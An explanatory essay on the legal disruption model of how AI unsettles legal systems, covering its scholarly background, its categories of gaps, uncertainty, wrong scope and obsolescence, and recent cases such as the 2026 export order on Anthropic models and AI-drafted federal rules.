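# The legal disruption model: how AI changes legal systems

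## Why a general model, and how disruption begins

The legal disruption model is a theory of how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), unsettle legal systems and how those systems respond. Hin-Yan Liu, Matthijs Maas, John Danaher, Luisa Scarcella, Michaela Lexer and Léonard Van Rompaey published it in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* in September 2020. Liu coordinated a research group on the subject at the University of Copenhagen, and Maas worked in it.

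Liu, Maas and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, divide legal disruption into two stages. First, a technology lets people do new things, and at some point, which they call the disruptive moment, the people who run a legal system perceive that existing law no longer fits. Then the legal system adapts its rules, hands work over to technology, or fails. They built the model for AI but expect it to apply, with minor changes, to other emerging technologies. When he announced the article, Danaher suggested that the model could describe how technology disrupts any system of norms.

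Much of the dispute about the model is over whether anyone needs one. Lawyers had been arguing for over twenty years about whether a new technology deserves legal study of its own, and the six authors present their work as part of that argument.

### From horses to robots

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject was no better founded than a "law of the horse". *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) points out that many cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. A course that collected these cases would be shallow, it argues, because the principles that decide them belong to property, contract and tort. Easterbrook advised his audience to "develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks". He also noted that courts had not yet worked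 out when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, and he saw little chance that they would do better with a technology that was changing much faster.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, accepted Easterbrook's standard that a special subject should teach something about law in general. He argued that cyberspace met it by showing the limits of law as a regulator and ways around them. Lessig identified four modalities of regulation, or kinds of constraint on what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Computer code is a form of architecture. A site that requires a password keeps strangers out much as a locked door does. Lessig observed in *The Laws of Cyberspace* that most users have no choice about obeying code.

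Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, later objected that Lessig put too much weight on market choices and so reduced social problems to a heap of individual decisions. That criticism leaves the fourfold list standing, and the list is what Liu and colleagues take from him. (Easterbrook, oddly enough, had recommended something similar in the same talk: a protocol under which every file would carry its own copying terms and computers would settle the payment.)

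The quarrel resumed in 2015 over robots. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Ryan Calo argued that three essential qualities of robots would matter to law: embodiment (a robot can physically hurt someone), emergence (it may behave in ways its programmers did not spell out) and social valence (people react to it as something between a thing and a person). Jack Balkin replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* that looking for essential qualities was a mistake, because people keep finding new uses for a technology and its important features change with them. In 1991, for example, a scholar might have thought the essence of the internet was that it let people easily send information beyond the reach of governments. By 1999 lawyers were worrying about filtering and surveillance, and by 2008 the striking feature seemed to be how easily strangers could organise and work together. Balkin wanted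 regulators to ask which features of social life a technology makes *salient*, or brings to the foreground.

Liu and colleagues side with Balkin but make two criticisms. First, he writes as though technology mostly exposes existing problems, when it can also create new ones. Second, his test picks out salient problems but gives regulators no way to tell which of them matter more.

### The case against one domain at a time

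Their own argument starts from the fact that legislators and scholars were handling AI one application at a time, and it rests on five premises about that approach.

1. Attention follows publicity. A laboratory demonstration or a shocking misuse draws regulators in, and neither is a good guide to a technology's actual effect on society.
2. Separate treatment deals with symptoms. Lawyers discuss autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and self-driving cars under the highway code. Yet both raise the questions of who is liable, how to stop one accident from setting off others, and how to treat a machine that is neither quite an actor nor quite an object.
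3. Patterns appear only in retrospect. Without a framework, nobody can tell early on whether a problem is superficial, so that a new rule will fix it, or structural, so that a new rule may entrench it.
4. Near-term problems crowd out the rest. Who pays when an autonomous system does harm gets a great deal of study. Whether some other means would serve the purposes of liability law better gets little.
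5. A one-off solution assumes that technology stands still. Early detectors of deepfakes, for instance, relied on flaws that disappeared within months.

They also give a reason specific to AI. Law divides the world into agents and objects, and AI seems to fit neither category, so studying it may teach lawyers something about the categories.

The argument seems to depend most on the second and fifth premises, and the first seems the weakest.

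Attention follows publicity for political reasons, and a better theory would not obviously change that. Newspapers will go on covering killer robots whatever model law professors use. The failure of piecemeal regulation is a reason to compare domains, but it does not show that rules should become more uniform across them, as Liu and colleagues hope for vehicles, weapons and trading software. Armies buy weapons to harm people, and commuters don't buy cars for that purpose, so a liability rule that suits one may be absurd for the other.

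Bennett Moses (2007) made an earlier case for general theory in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, after noticing similar puzzles in fields as different as organ transplants and computer hacking. Sceptics distrust general theory. According to *Against Cyberlaw*, law grows slowly through experience, and drawing principles from a mature body of law is much safer than deriving new law from first principles. Liu and colleagues partly agree. They call AI and law a vantage point on the whole of law rather than a subject of its own, which puts them closer to Easterbrook than their fondness for Lessig suggests.

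### Does ordinary doctrine cope?

A simpler objection is that courts have always dealt with new machines and will deal with these. Dutch theft law, whose history Leenes (2019) recounts in *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, is a good test. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a dentist in The Hague who had tampered with his meter had stolen electricity. The criminal code was written for things one can carry off, but the court reasoned that electricity has value and an owner can control and transfer it. In 1982 the court extended this reasoning to money in a bank account, and a year later a lower court extended it to computer data.

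This reasoning did not fit some later cases. In 1995 the Supreme Court noted that a victim whom a robber had forced to reveal a PIN code still had the code afterwards. In 1996 it held that copied files were not "goods". But in 2012 it found that a player of the online game Runescape could be robbed of a virtual mask and amulet, since only one player at a time can have them.

So the courts coped for ninety years, mostly by broadening and narrowing the meaning of one word. They also made some mistakes, and Leenes points out that judges must now decide case by case whether a piece of data resembles electricity or a copied file. For a single doctrine, the objection looks largely right.

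Liu and colleagues grant that law absorbs moderate shocks through gradual change, but argue that the serious effects may be indirect and upset a balance that isn't at issue in any particular lawsuit. They mention mass unemployment. A lawyer could study the properties of AI systems for years without learning how to respond to it. Their argument is a little too easy, because a call for vigilance about unanticipated effects can hardly turn out wrong. To support it, they need a case in which every rule worked as before and the balance still shifted.

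*Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski 2021) uses privacy law to show how disruption begins. Before about 1890, American law had no privacy torts and hardly needed them, because drawing a likeness took time and skill, there was little market for private scandal, and neighbours could shame people who gossiped. Cheap cameras and newspapers that sold scandal removed those protections, and Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for new law to replace them. Camera drones have a similar effect, because a fence no longer helps and the photographer is too far away to shame. Kaminski describes this as a change in the "imagined regulatory scene", Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel's term for the typical situation people have in mind when they make or interpret a rule.

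### How much change counts

Legal disruption here means a change that displaces core presumptions of law, subverts its principles or systematically distorts how a legal system works. A hard case under existing rules, such as the dentist's electricity, is not enough. The cause does not have to be a machine. Liu and colleagues include private military companies, which sell armed force for profit, because they upset the rules on who controls the use of force and who is accountable for it.

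The high threshold is meant to provide the ranking that Balkin's test lacks. It also makes the category change over time, since a problem drops out once lawyers have settled it.

One of the responses in the second stage is to adapt the rules step by step from within. Where that succeeds, perhaps no core presumption had really given way. The paper lists the kinds of damage that count but gives no measure of how much is needed.

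### Affordances and the three obstacles

The legal disruption model uses a term from psychology, "affordance", to explain where disruption comes from. James Gibson, who studied visual perception, used the word for whatever an environment offers an animal, good or bad. A chair affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler, so an affordance depends on the agent as well as the object. It exists even if nobody has noticed it.

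Don Norman brought the term "affordance" into design and pointed out that an affordance is useless to a designer if users can't perceive it. Designers therefore add signifiers, which are cues that show people what they can do and where. Liu and colleagues return to Gibson's version because legal trouble often comes from uses that nobody intended or advertised, whereas designers want people to find the intended ones.

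They then adapt a scheme from the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu, who had asked what can be done with an egg. Three obstacles may stand between people and an action:

| Obstacle | What is missing | The authors' example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvented | the technical capacity | emulation of a whole brain |
| Unperceived | awareness that the action is possible | an undiscovered security flaw |
| Unexploited | willingness, because norms stand in the way | using AI to make torture more effective |

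Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, illustrate all three. The first is invention. Humanitarian law has long aimed to reduce needless suffering, and advocates of these weapons promise better compliance with two of its central rules, distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (no excessive harm to civilians). If the weapons did improve compliance, objections based on humanitarian law would lose their force and an army might even have a duty to use them, which would unsettle the law without anyone breaking it.

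The perception that such weapons could be deployed raises different problems. People start asking who controls them, who is responsible for what they do, and how their existence puts pressure on rival states. These questions can arise before a working weapon exists, and lawmakers can sometimes act in advance, as they did with exploding bullets and blinding lasers. They can also misjudge what will need regulating, as international lawyers did in the 1960s when they proposed a treaty for the centre of the Earth.

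The last obstacle to disruption is reluctance to use the technology, which ends when somebody goes ahead. The 2020 paper described battlefield deployment as still to come and predicted that it would raise problems the earlier debate had missed. It also cited a 2019 proposal to connect AI to the American nuclear force because warning times had become so short. People had thought of that use and could see how to attempt it, but serious misgivings held them back.

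This is why one technology can cause several disruptive moments years apart. Engineers remove the first obstacle, someone's insight removes the second, and a change in what people are willing to do removes the third. These changes can happen at different times and in different countries. By the time the last obstacle is gone, the invention may be old and its link to the legal trouble hard to see.

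The obstacles don't always arise in this order. People debated killer robots well before anyone could build a good one, so perception can come before invention. The paper partly acknowledges this when it says that merely thinking about a technology can expose inconsistencies in the law. The obstacles therefore work better as a checklist than as a timeline.

Disruption also differs in where it starts. It is intrinsic when it begins with the legal system's own use of a technology. For example, police adopt facial recognition to enforce the existing criminal law, and its effects on behaviour and other legal norms then undermine that law. Disruption is extrinsic when people take up a technology for their own reasons. Companies don't develop self-driving cars to comply better with the highway code, but the code has to change because of them. A single technology can cause both kinds of disruption,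 as when a police force buys a system that a company first developed for shops. Intrinsic disruption is probably harder to detect, because the officials who would have to notice it also wanted the tool.

### Is there a moment at all?

A disruptive moment is the point at which people in a legal system perceive that a new affordance has put existing law out of balance. Liu and colleagues say that this realisation may be sudden, as it perhaps was with nuclear weapons, or may come only after the imbalance has slowly built up and become obvious. They say that no precise definition is possible because so much depends on the context and on who is affected. They also admit that identifying a disruptive moment in real time would require more detail than they give.

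That admission weakens their complaint that piecemeal regulation finds patterns only in retrospect. They describe two ways of using the model. A descriptive user counts as disruptive whatever a legal system has already recognised as beyond its present rules, which they concede is also retrospective. A predictive user argues that officials *ought* to recognise a disruption they have so far missed. This argument needs a standard, and the authors offer three without choosing between them: the regulators' own stated goals, the basic conditions of human social life, or ordinary political principles. Two people could therefore apply the model to the same technology and disagree about whether it had disrupted anything.

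Two American legal scholars question a more basic assumption, that technology itself disrupts law. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, rejects the idea that some technologies are so exceptional that they force law to change. If they did, she reasons, the same technology would lead to the same sequence of legal responses everywhere, and it does not. The United States granted a patent on the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. Canada's patent law uses almost identical words, but Canada refused a patent, and its Supreme Court ruled out patents on higher animals. Jones concludes that law helps to construct technology, because judges, regulators and legislators decide what a thing is and whether it is new. Kaminski makes a related point, first put forward in her 2017 article on AI authorship, that a feature of a technology disrupts law only because earlier lawmakers and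 judges built the law so that this feature would matter.

Neither Jones nor Kaminski addresses the 2020 article by name. Jones wrote three years before it. Kaminski wrote a year after it and does not cite it, though it cites her 2017 article in a footnote.

Liu and colleagues draw on Balkin, which answers part of the criticism. Jones presents her own argument as an extension of Balkin's reply to Calo, and Liu and colleagues likewise do not derive legal problems from a technology's fixed properties. They expect effects to differ between jurisdictions, and they say that the technology is not the root cause when disruption comes from people recognising a new use for it.

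But their sequence is very close to the one Jones set out to refute, in which a technology permits new conduct, the conduct strains society, existing law falls short and legal change follows. In their first stage, law is mainly what gets disrupted. Apart from intrinsic disruption, they say little about how earlier legal choices made a given affordance troublesome, and Balkin's stress on social use does not explain this either. Jones herself allows that starting from a technology and working towards law remains a viable method. On that basis, the model can still be used to organise an inquiry, but it is weaker as an account of causes.

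Kaminski's imagined scene suggests another approach. An analyst could list the practical difficulties a rule depends on but doesn't state, such as the cost of following a suspect all day, and watch for one to disappear, rather than wait for officials to perceive an imbalance. This method still isn't neutral, because people can interpret the same past differently. Kaminski compares two scholars of the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by American police. Orin Kerr wants judges to restore the balance of an imaginary time before modern tools, when officers were free to watch anyone in public. Laura Donohue sees the same past as a time when police lacked the resources to watch people for long.

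## Legal development: gaps, uncertainty, wrong scope and obsolescence

Legal development means adapting rules within the existing legal order. It is the most familiar response to a disruptive moment. For example, legislators may amend a statute, a court may broaden the meaning of a word, or governments may add a protocol to a treaty. Liu and colleagues expect new technology to create pressure for legal development in four ways. A technology may expose a gap that needs new rules, make it uncertain how existing rules apply, leave a rule with the wrong scope, or make a rule obsolete.

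The list comes from Maas's earlier work on international law, and Maas took it from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, drew it from disputes over railways, computers, genetic testing and in vitro fertilisation. She wanted to identify the problems behind the long-standing complaint that law lags behind technology.

### Telling the four apart

One of her examples, standard in legal theory, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose the town made the rule to keep the park quiet. If lawyers disagree about whether a new machine is a vehicle, the law is uncertain. If the ban plainly covers a silent car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, the rule is over-inclusive. If it misses a noisy craft that flies overhead, the rule is under-inclusive. If every vehicle becomes silent, the rule is obsolete. If a problem arises that the town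 has no rule about at all, the law has a gap.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a legal gap: military AI that could track a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. Deterrence depends on some weapons surviving a first strike, so a state that could find them all would undermine it. The remedy might be a new treaty or institution. By contrast, they suggest governments could plausibly deal with autonomous weapons by adding a protocol to the existing Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States might not agree to either measure. Bennett Moses used a broader category than "gap", the need for special laws, which included laws that encourage a technology or coordinate its use, such as railway subsidies and traffic rules.

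Uncertainty arises when something new fits no legal category, fits several categories with conflicting rules, or blurs a category that used to be clear. In vitro fertilisation made the word "mother" ambiguous, because one woman can now supply the egg and another give birth. Some AI systems may similarly fall between agent and object, and rules of responsibility depend on that distinction. A legislature or court can resolve the uncertainty by clarifying the rule. Careful drafting can reduce ordinary vagueness, for instance by stating whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but Bennett Moses points out that it can't do the same for an invention nobody foresaw.

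When a rule has the wrong scope, its meaning may be clear, but the result defeats its purpose. Liu and colleagues cite Shawn Bayern's argument that American law lets someone form a limited liability company and place it under an algorithm's control through its operating agreement. Company law would then give legal personality to something its drafters never had in mind. Thomas Burri has argued that if one EU country had such a company, the others would have to recognise it. Some scholars doubt that courts would accept the arrangement. The remedy is to rewrite the rule so that it expressly includes or excludes the new case.

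The company is a slightly odd example. Bennett Moses excluded lawyers' inventions, such as tax loopholes, because people design them to get around a rule, whereas railways caused legal problems by accident.

### Three ways to become obsolete

A rule can become obsolete because people stop doing what it regulates. Laws about telegraphs are the usual example, and if machines replaced soldiers, the rules on prisoners of war might become obsolete too. Liu and colleagues think that this is rare and mostly harmless. It does harm when people switch to an activity that causes the same damage but falls outside the rule. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for copying onto digital tape, but people then began copying over the internet, which the Act did not cover.

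A rule can also become obsolete when an assumption that justified it stops being true. Some American states once let farmers claim for damage by wandering cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. The rule protected the open range because fencing was expensive, but barbed wire later made fencing cheap. The 2020 paper's example is the human right to work, which assumes that societies will keep needing most people's labour. The authors argue that if AI left much of the population unemployable, the right might need to be replaced with other ideas of meaning and productivity.

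That example stretches the scheme, because mass unemployment is a chain of economic effects. Bennett Moses excluded legal changes that come about that way and confined the scheme to technologies that prompt legal change by their very existence. It is also unclear whether the right would be obsolete, since people who had lost any chance of a job might want it more than ever.

Finally, a law may cost too much to enforce. Radar detectors help speeding drivers avoid the police, and deepfakes may make it harder to prove a crime. Officials can try to suppress such tools, as New York's police did in 2019 when they demanded that Google remove drink-driving checkpoints from its Waze app. Officials can also steer how a technology is designed. When digital telephone networks made wiretapping difficult, the American government required companies to choose networks that allowed it. Liu and colleagues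 expect steering to be more common with AI, because AI has too many legitimate uses for a ban to be practical.

### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw two AI models without a law made for that purpose. Early that month President Trump issued an executive order providing for voluntary testing of advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

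Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

The two measures don't strictly contradict each other, because the clause limited only what the executive order authorised and didn't affect older statutes. But the case still looks like a gap in the law. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from an existing or new statute. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

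AI can also make it uncertain how existing law applies. American regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its answers. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The government might reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method known as distillation.

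The essay answers that reply with an analogy to software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can work back from object code to source code with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as an export of this kind. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't count either, since the possibility of working back to source code doesn't.

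The scope of the law is also a problem. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The House of Representatives evidently thought that export law covered too little, as in January it had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that addressed part of the problem. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop people from evading restrictions on chips and servers by using data centres in third countries. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes it as closing a loophole that had let Chinese companies use chips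 they could not buy. The bureau's announcement does not mention access to models.

The choice of category affects who fixes the problem. Congress has to fill the gap, but a court can say what "release" means, and an agency can often adjust the scope of its own rules. An official in a hurry therefore has good reason to treat a gap as an uncertainty. The result may not be much of a legal development. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, noted in October that the government had not published its framework for testing models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

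### Software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is a more orderly case. The original directive, from 1985, made producers liable for harm from defective products even if they had not been careless. It defined products as movable things and expressly included electricity, unlike the law the Dutch judges applied in 1921. It was less clear whether software counted as a product, especially when customers downloaded it or used it online. Bennett Moses recorded the same doubt in the United States, where classifying a medical program as a product or a service could determine whether a patient harmed by it had to prove negligence.

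The revised directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, settles the matter by listing software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and applies however the software is supplied. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that come onto the market after that date, and the old rules still govern earlier products.

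This addresses uncertainty, but the EU also had to decide on scope. It excluded free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also dealt with an outdated assumption. Under the 1985 rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That made sense for a kettle, but a software company can change its product every week after selling it. The revised directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software or missing security updates under the manufacturer's control.

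The fix leaves a new uncertainty. A chatbot's dangerous medical advice may be hard to classify because the preamble says that information is not a product.

Drafters can try to avoid these problems with broader wording. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) gives American copyright law as an example of a rule that can extend to new technology, because it restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed". Bennett Moses is doubtful about the technique in general. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one device, so a drafter might specify a stopping distance instead. That would still be unfair to the maker of a car that stops slowly but can't hurt anyone. Only something like a duty to preserve human life would be broad enough to suit every invention, and it would give car makers almost no guidance.

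### Cheap copies of programs

Software companies usually sell object code and keep the source code to themselves. Rebuilding the source code of a video game used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) that hobbyists were now doing it with AI. AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had also appeared, and they mostly worked. Games suit this use of AI because an agent can automatically check its version against the original.

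Copyright law has not changed, but the labour of cloning a program used to limit copying, and much of that labour is no longer needed. This seems to involve two kinds of obsolescence, because an assumption behind the law has weakened and enforcement may become too expensive if thousands of people can each make their own clone. It is also uncertain whether a given clone copies protected code or merely does the same job. A court could answer that question without reducing the cost of enforcement.

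There is still little evidence of obsolescence. In October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Its closure doesn't show that software companies are unable to protect their products.

Easy reconstruction weakens the analogy in the Harvard essay from four months earlier, which described recovering source code from object code as difficult and inefficient. If AI makes this recovery routine, the government could argue that the exemption for object code is itself out of date.

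### Sorting by question

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sorts such problems into three kinds of uncertainty. Application uncertainty concerns what the law is, and includes gaps and overlaps between rules. Normative uncertainty concerns whether the law achieves its aims, and institutional uncertainty concerns who should decide. For example, it may be unclear whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to a self-driving car. If the limit's purpose was to allow for slow human reactions, perhaps it shouldn't apply, but if its purpose was to save fuel, it still makes sense. It may also be unclear whether a court, a legislature or a road-safety agency should decide, because each lacks something it would need to settle the matter.

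This scheme better explains the June order, where much of the dispute was about who had the authority to act. Bennett Moses discusses agencies, courts and law reform bodies at length, but Liu and colleagues borrowed only her four categories, which do not include these institutions. Crootof and Ard also help people avoid arguing at cross purposes, for example by separating the question of whether Uber drivers are employees under present law from the question of whether treating them as employees is fair.

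Their scheme is less good at handling legal problems that involve no uncertainty. A software company that cannot afford to sue ten thousand copiers may know exactly what the law is, what it is for and which court to go to. Crootof and Ard could call this normative uncertainty, since the law is not achieving its purpose, but the older list has a specific category for it. Similarly, governments might all agree that no treaty forbids using AI to hunt for submarines, and that a treaty should.

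Crootof and Ard also reject the idea, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues, that a technology must be "legally disruptive" to deserve this kind of analysis. Crootof and Ard seem to be right about legal development, since the EU could revise its liability rules without overturning any core presumption of law. Hopster and Maas draw a more useful distinction between first-order problems, which lawyers can settle under existing norms, and second-order disruptions, which call the norms themselves into question. How the law of war applies to an autonomous weapon is a first-order problem. A second-order disruption arises when critics argue that such weapons leave nobody responsible and so make that law inapplicable. Most of the cases above are first-order problems, but the blurring of agent and object may be a second-order disruption.

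### When the law stays as it is

After a disruptive moment, neglect, lobbying or political deadlock may leave the law unchanged, which Liu and colleagues call the default outcome. They distinguish this from a false alarm, in which the law was adequate all along. For example, traffic rules did not need amending when cars acquired electric windows.

American railways are an example of the harm the default can do. In 1842 a court held that railway workers accepted the risks of their job, partly because they were best placed to prevent accidents. Better brakes and automatic couplers later made the companies better able to prevent them, but the law gave the companies little incentive to buy the equipment. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required safety equipment and barred companies without it from arguing that workers had accepted the risk. Crootof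 and Ard argue more generally that under a permissive approach, the people harmed by a technology have to press for new rules and may lack the numbers or political power to succeed.

Liu and colleagues doubt that the default can last when the disruption is real. They expect tension to build until it causes another disruptive moment or starts to erode the law. The railways fit this prediction, but it is hard to test because Liu and colleagues set no time limit. If the law stays the same and nothing goes wrong, they can also say that the disruption was imaginary.

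Even successful repairs can make the law less coherent, because lawmakers in different fields may solve similar problems in incompatible ways. Liu and colleagues argue that this also makes the law less able to withstand the next shock. Illinois courts once treated a railway line as a public thoroughfare, which supported the argument that the company need not fence it to protect animals. In a later case they took the contrary view and again ruled for the railway. American export law may be developing a similar inconsistency. The government now restricts remote use of certain chips, but its power to restrict remote use of a model running on them depends on a disputed reading of the word "release". There may be good reasons for the difference, but lawmakers who fix problems one at a time don't have to give them.

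Changing the law to deal with AI can also make it less settled for people. If courts rethink what responsibility means to decide who answers for an unpredictable machine, human defendants may ask why the new reasoning doesn't apply to them. Liu and colleagues also worry that lawyers who are busy fixing legal doctrine will miss a decline in its importance. For example, legislators could perfect the highway code for self-driving cars after manufacturers had already determined, through their software, how everyone travels.

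## Displacement and destruction: when technology replaces law or law fails

Legal displacement means pursuing regulatory aims through technology instead of the usual legal means. It usually begins when a new tool lets officials do something they could not do before, rather than when a rule breaks down, so Liu and colleagues mostly treat it as intrinsic disruption. It takes two forms. Automation uses AI to write, apply or enforce rules that still exist. Replacement arranges people's surroundings so that nobody has to state a rule.

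### Automating the rules

Speed cameras are a simple case of automation. A police force could add facial recognition to identify the driver and a program to issue the fine. Liu and colleagues call this a soft form of displacement, because the speed limit remains and the police may enforce it better. Better enforcement can cause problems, since legislators often write rules on the unstated assumption that officials will be lenient. A driver who briefly breaks the limit to overtake a lorry is rarely fined. If a machine fines every such driver, the law becomes much harsher even though its wording hasn't changed.

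AI can also write the rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, according to one attendee. He typed in a topic from the audience and got back something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to seek comments on a proposed rule. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, according to meeting notes. He wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

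One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan also called the department the "point of the spear", but two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical, and one attributed the phrase to marketing. Other agencies use AI for parts of rulemaking too. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether members of the public support or oppose a proposed rule.

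American law requires agencies to use reasoning to arrive at a rule, but it is hard to show how an AI system reached its conclusions. Liu and colleagues expect people to notice and challenge such tools, so displacement would lead to a new disruptive moment and then to legal development. Their example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court required a warning to judges who use an algorithm's risk scores in sentencing.

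The defendant in that case knew about his score, but people who object to a regulation may not know whether AI helped write it. In Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not disclose which rules they wrote with AI and that readers may not be able to tell. Courts also presume that officials have done their work properly. The feedback that Liu and colleagues expect may therefore never start.

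### The legal singularity

A system that could predict how courts would decide any case might also be used to tell people in advance what to do. A legislature now has to choose between a precise rule, such as a speed limit, and a vague standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. A predictive system could turn the standard into a separate instruction for each driver on each stretch of road. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie develop this idea in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They foresee a "functionally complete" legal order, in which practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. As evidence that this is feasible, they report models that predict outcomes under one doctrine of American tax law with over 90% accuracy.

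Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, agrees that law is slow, expensive and easier for the rich to use, but argues that such a system would be a substitute for law rather than a perfected version of it. "Autopoiesis" is the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term for the way a system reproduces itself. Law does so when lawyers and judges argue from earlier decisions and sometimes depart from them. Markou describes four ways in which software interferes with this process:

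- It sorts people into categories before anyone can argue about whether the categories fit.
- It gives people a predicted result, and they adjust to the prediction instead of litigating.
- It limits what they can dispute to what a form or a score records.
- It shortens or removes the delay between detecting a breach and acting on it, which is when a hearing would take place.

Under such a system, officials' discretion passes to whoever chooses the training data and sets the thresholds, and those who make these choices are harder to take to court.

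Markou also borrows Reuben Binns's argument that a single judgment can overturn a long line of cases, whereas a single new data point barely changes a statistical model. This objection is good against the tax models but weaker against current AI systems, which can read a new judgment before they answer.

The claim that the result would be "no longer law" depends heavily on Luhmann's concept of law. Markou accepts that courts might regard the automated decisions as valid. The more practical worry is that people would lose the chance to contest them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Markou cites, calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income and got many of them wrong. Litigation and a Royal Commission eventually held the scheme to account, but only after officials had pursued many people for money they did not owe.

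Liu and colleagues classify the legal singularity as automation because legal norms would still exist. If Markou is right, that classification is too reassuring, because a rule that people can read but cannot realistically dispute is already close to replacement.

### Technological management

After a drone sighting closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, the British government widened the zone in which flying drones was illegal. Others wanted a device that would make it impossible to fly one there. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, uses the episode to introduce a range of tools from soft to hard. A surveillance camera is soft because a thief can still steal, though at greater risk. A golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on a fixed path is hard because the driver cannot steer it elsewhere. Brownsword calls hard control technological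 management, which determines what people can do rather than what they ought to do, as a legal rule does.

People do not always accept technology that forces them to comply with a rule. American regulators once favoured cars that would not start until the occupants had fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that the system would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, but Congress rejected it in 1974 as an intrusion into a private space.

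Liu and colleagues worry most about technology replacing law without anyone planning it. When law responds slowly, companies and agencies may use whatever technical controls they have instead. People may not notice these controls, and they are hard to remove later. There may also be no written norm to appeal against.

Some legal theorists go further, and William Lucy has written of the "death of law". Ződi and Bódig reply in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2025) that code moves legal guidance from one group of people to another. The driver of the golf cart no longer has a rule to follow, but legal rules can still apply to the company that designed it and the club that owns it. They think the theorists base their picture of law on crime, contract and tort, where people mostly decide for themselves how to comply. Modern states also rely on detailed technical requirements,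 such as the type of fire alarm a building must have, which are much easier to turn into code. The law may then apply to very few people or companies. For example, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms, covered 22 services belonging to six companies.

Ződi and Bódig's reply is convincing on whether law survives, since Congress decided whether the seat-belt device could go into cars. But they deliberately leave aside the risks to freedom, so they address the concerns of the person in the cart less well. They also concede that regulators who must negotiate with a handful of powerful companies may let technical control spread further than anyone intended, which would be very close to the unplanned replacement of law that Liu and colleagues fear.

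### Erosion and decline

Legal destruction is the sustained failure of regulation. Erosion, its milder form, affects a particular legal framework. The rules clearly need to change, but no one manages to change them.

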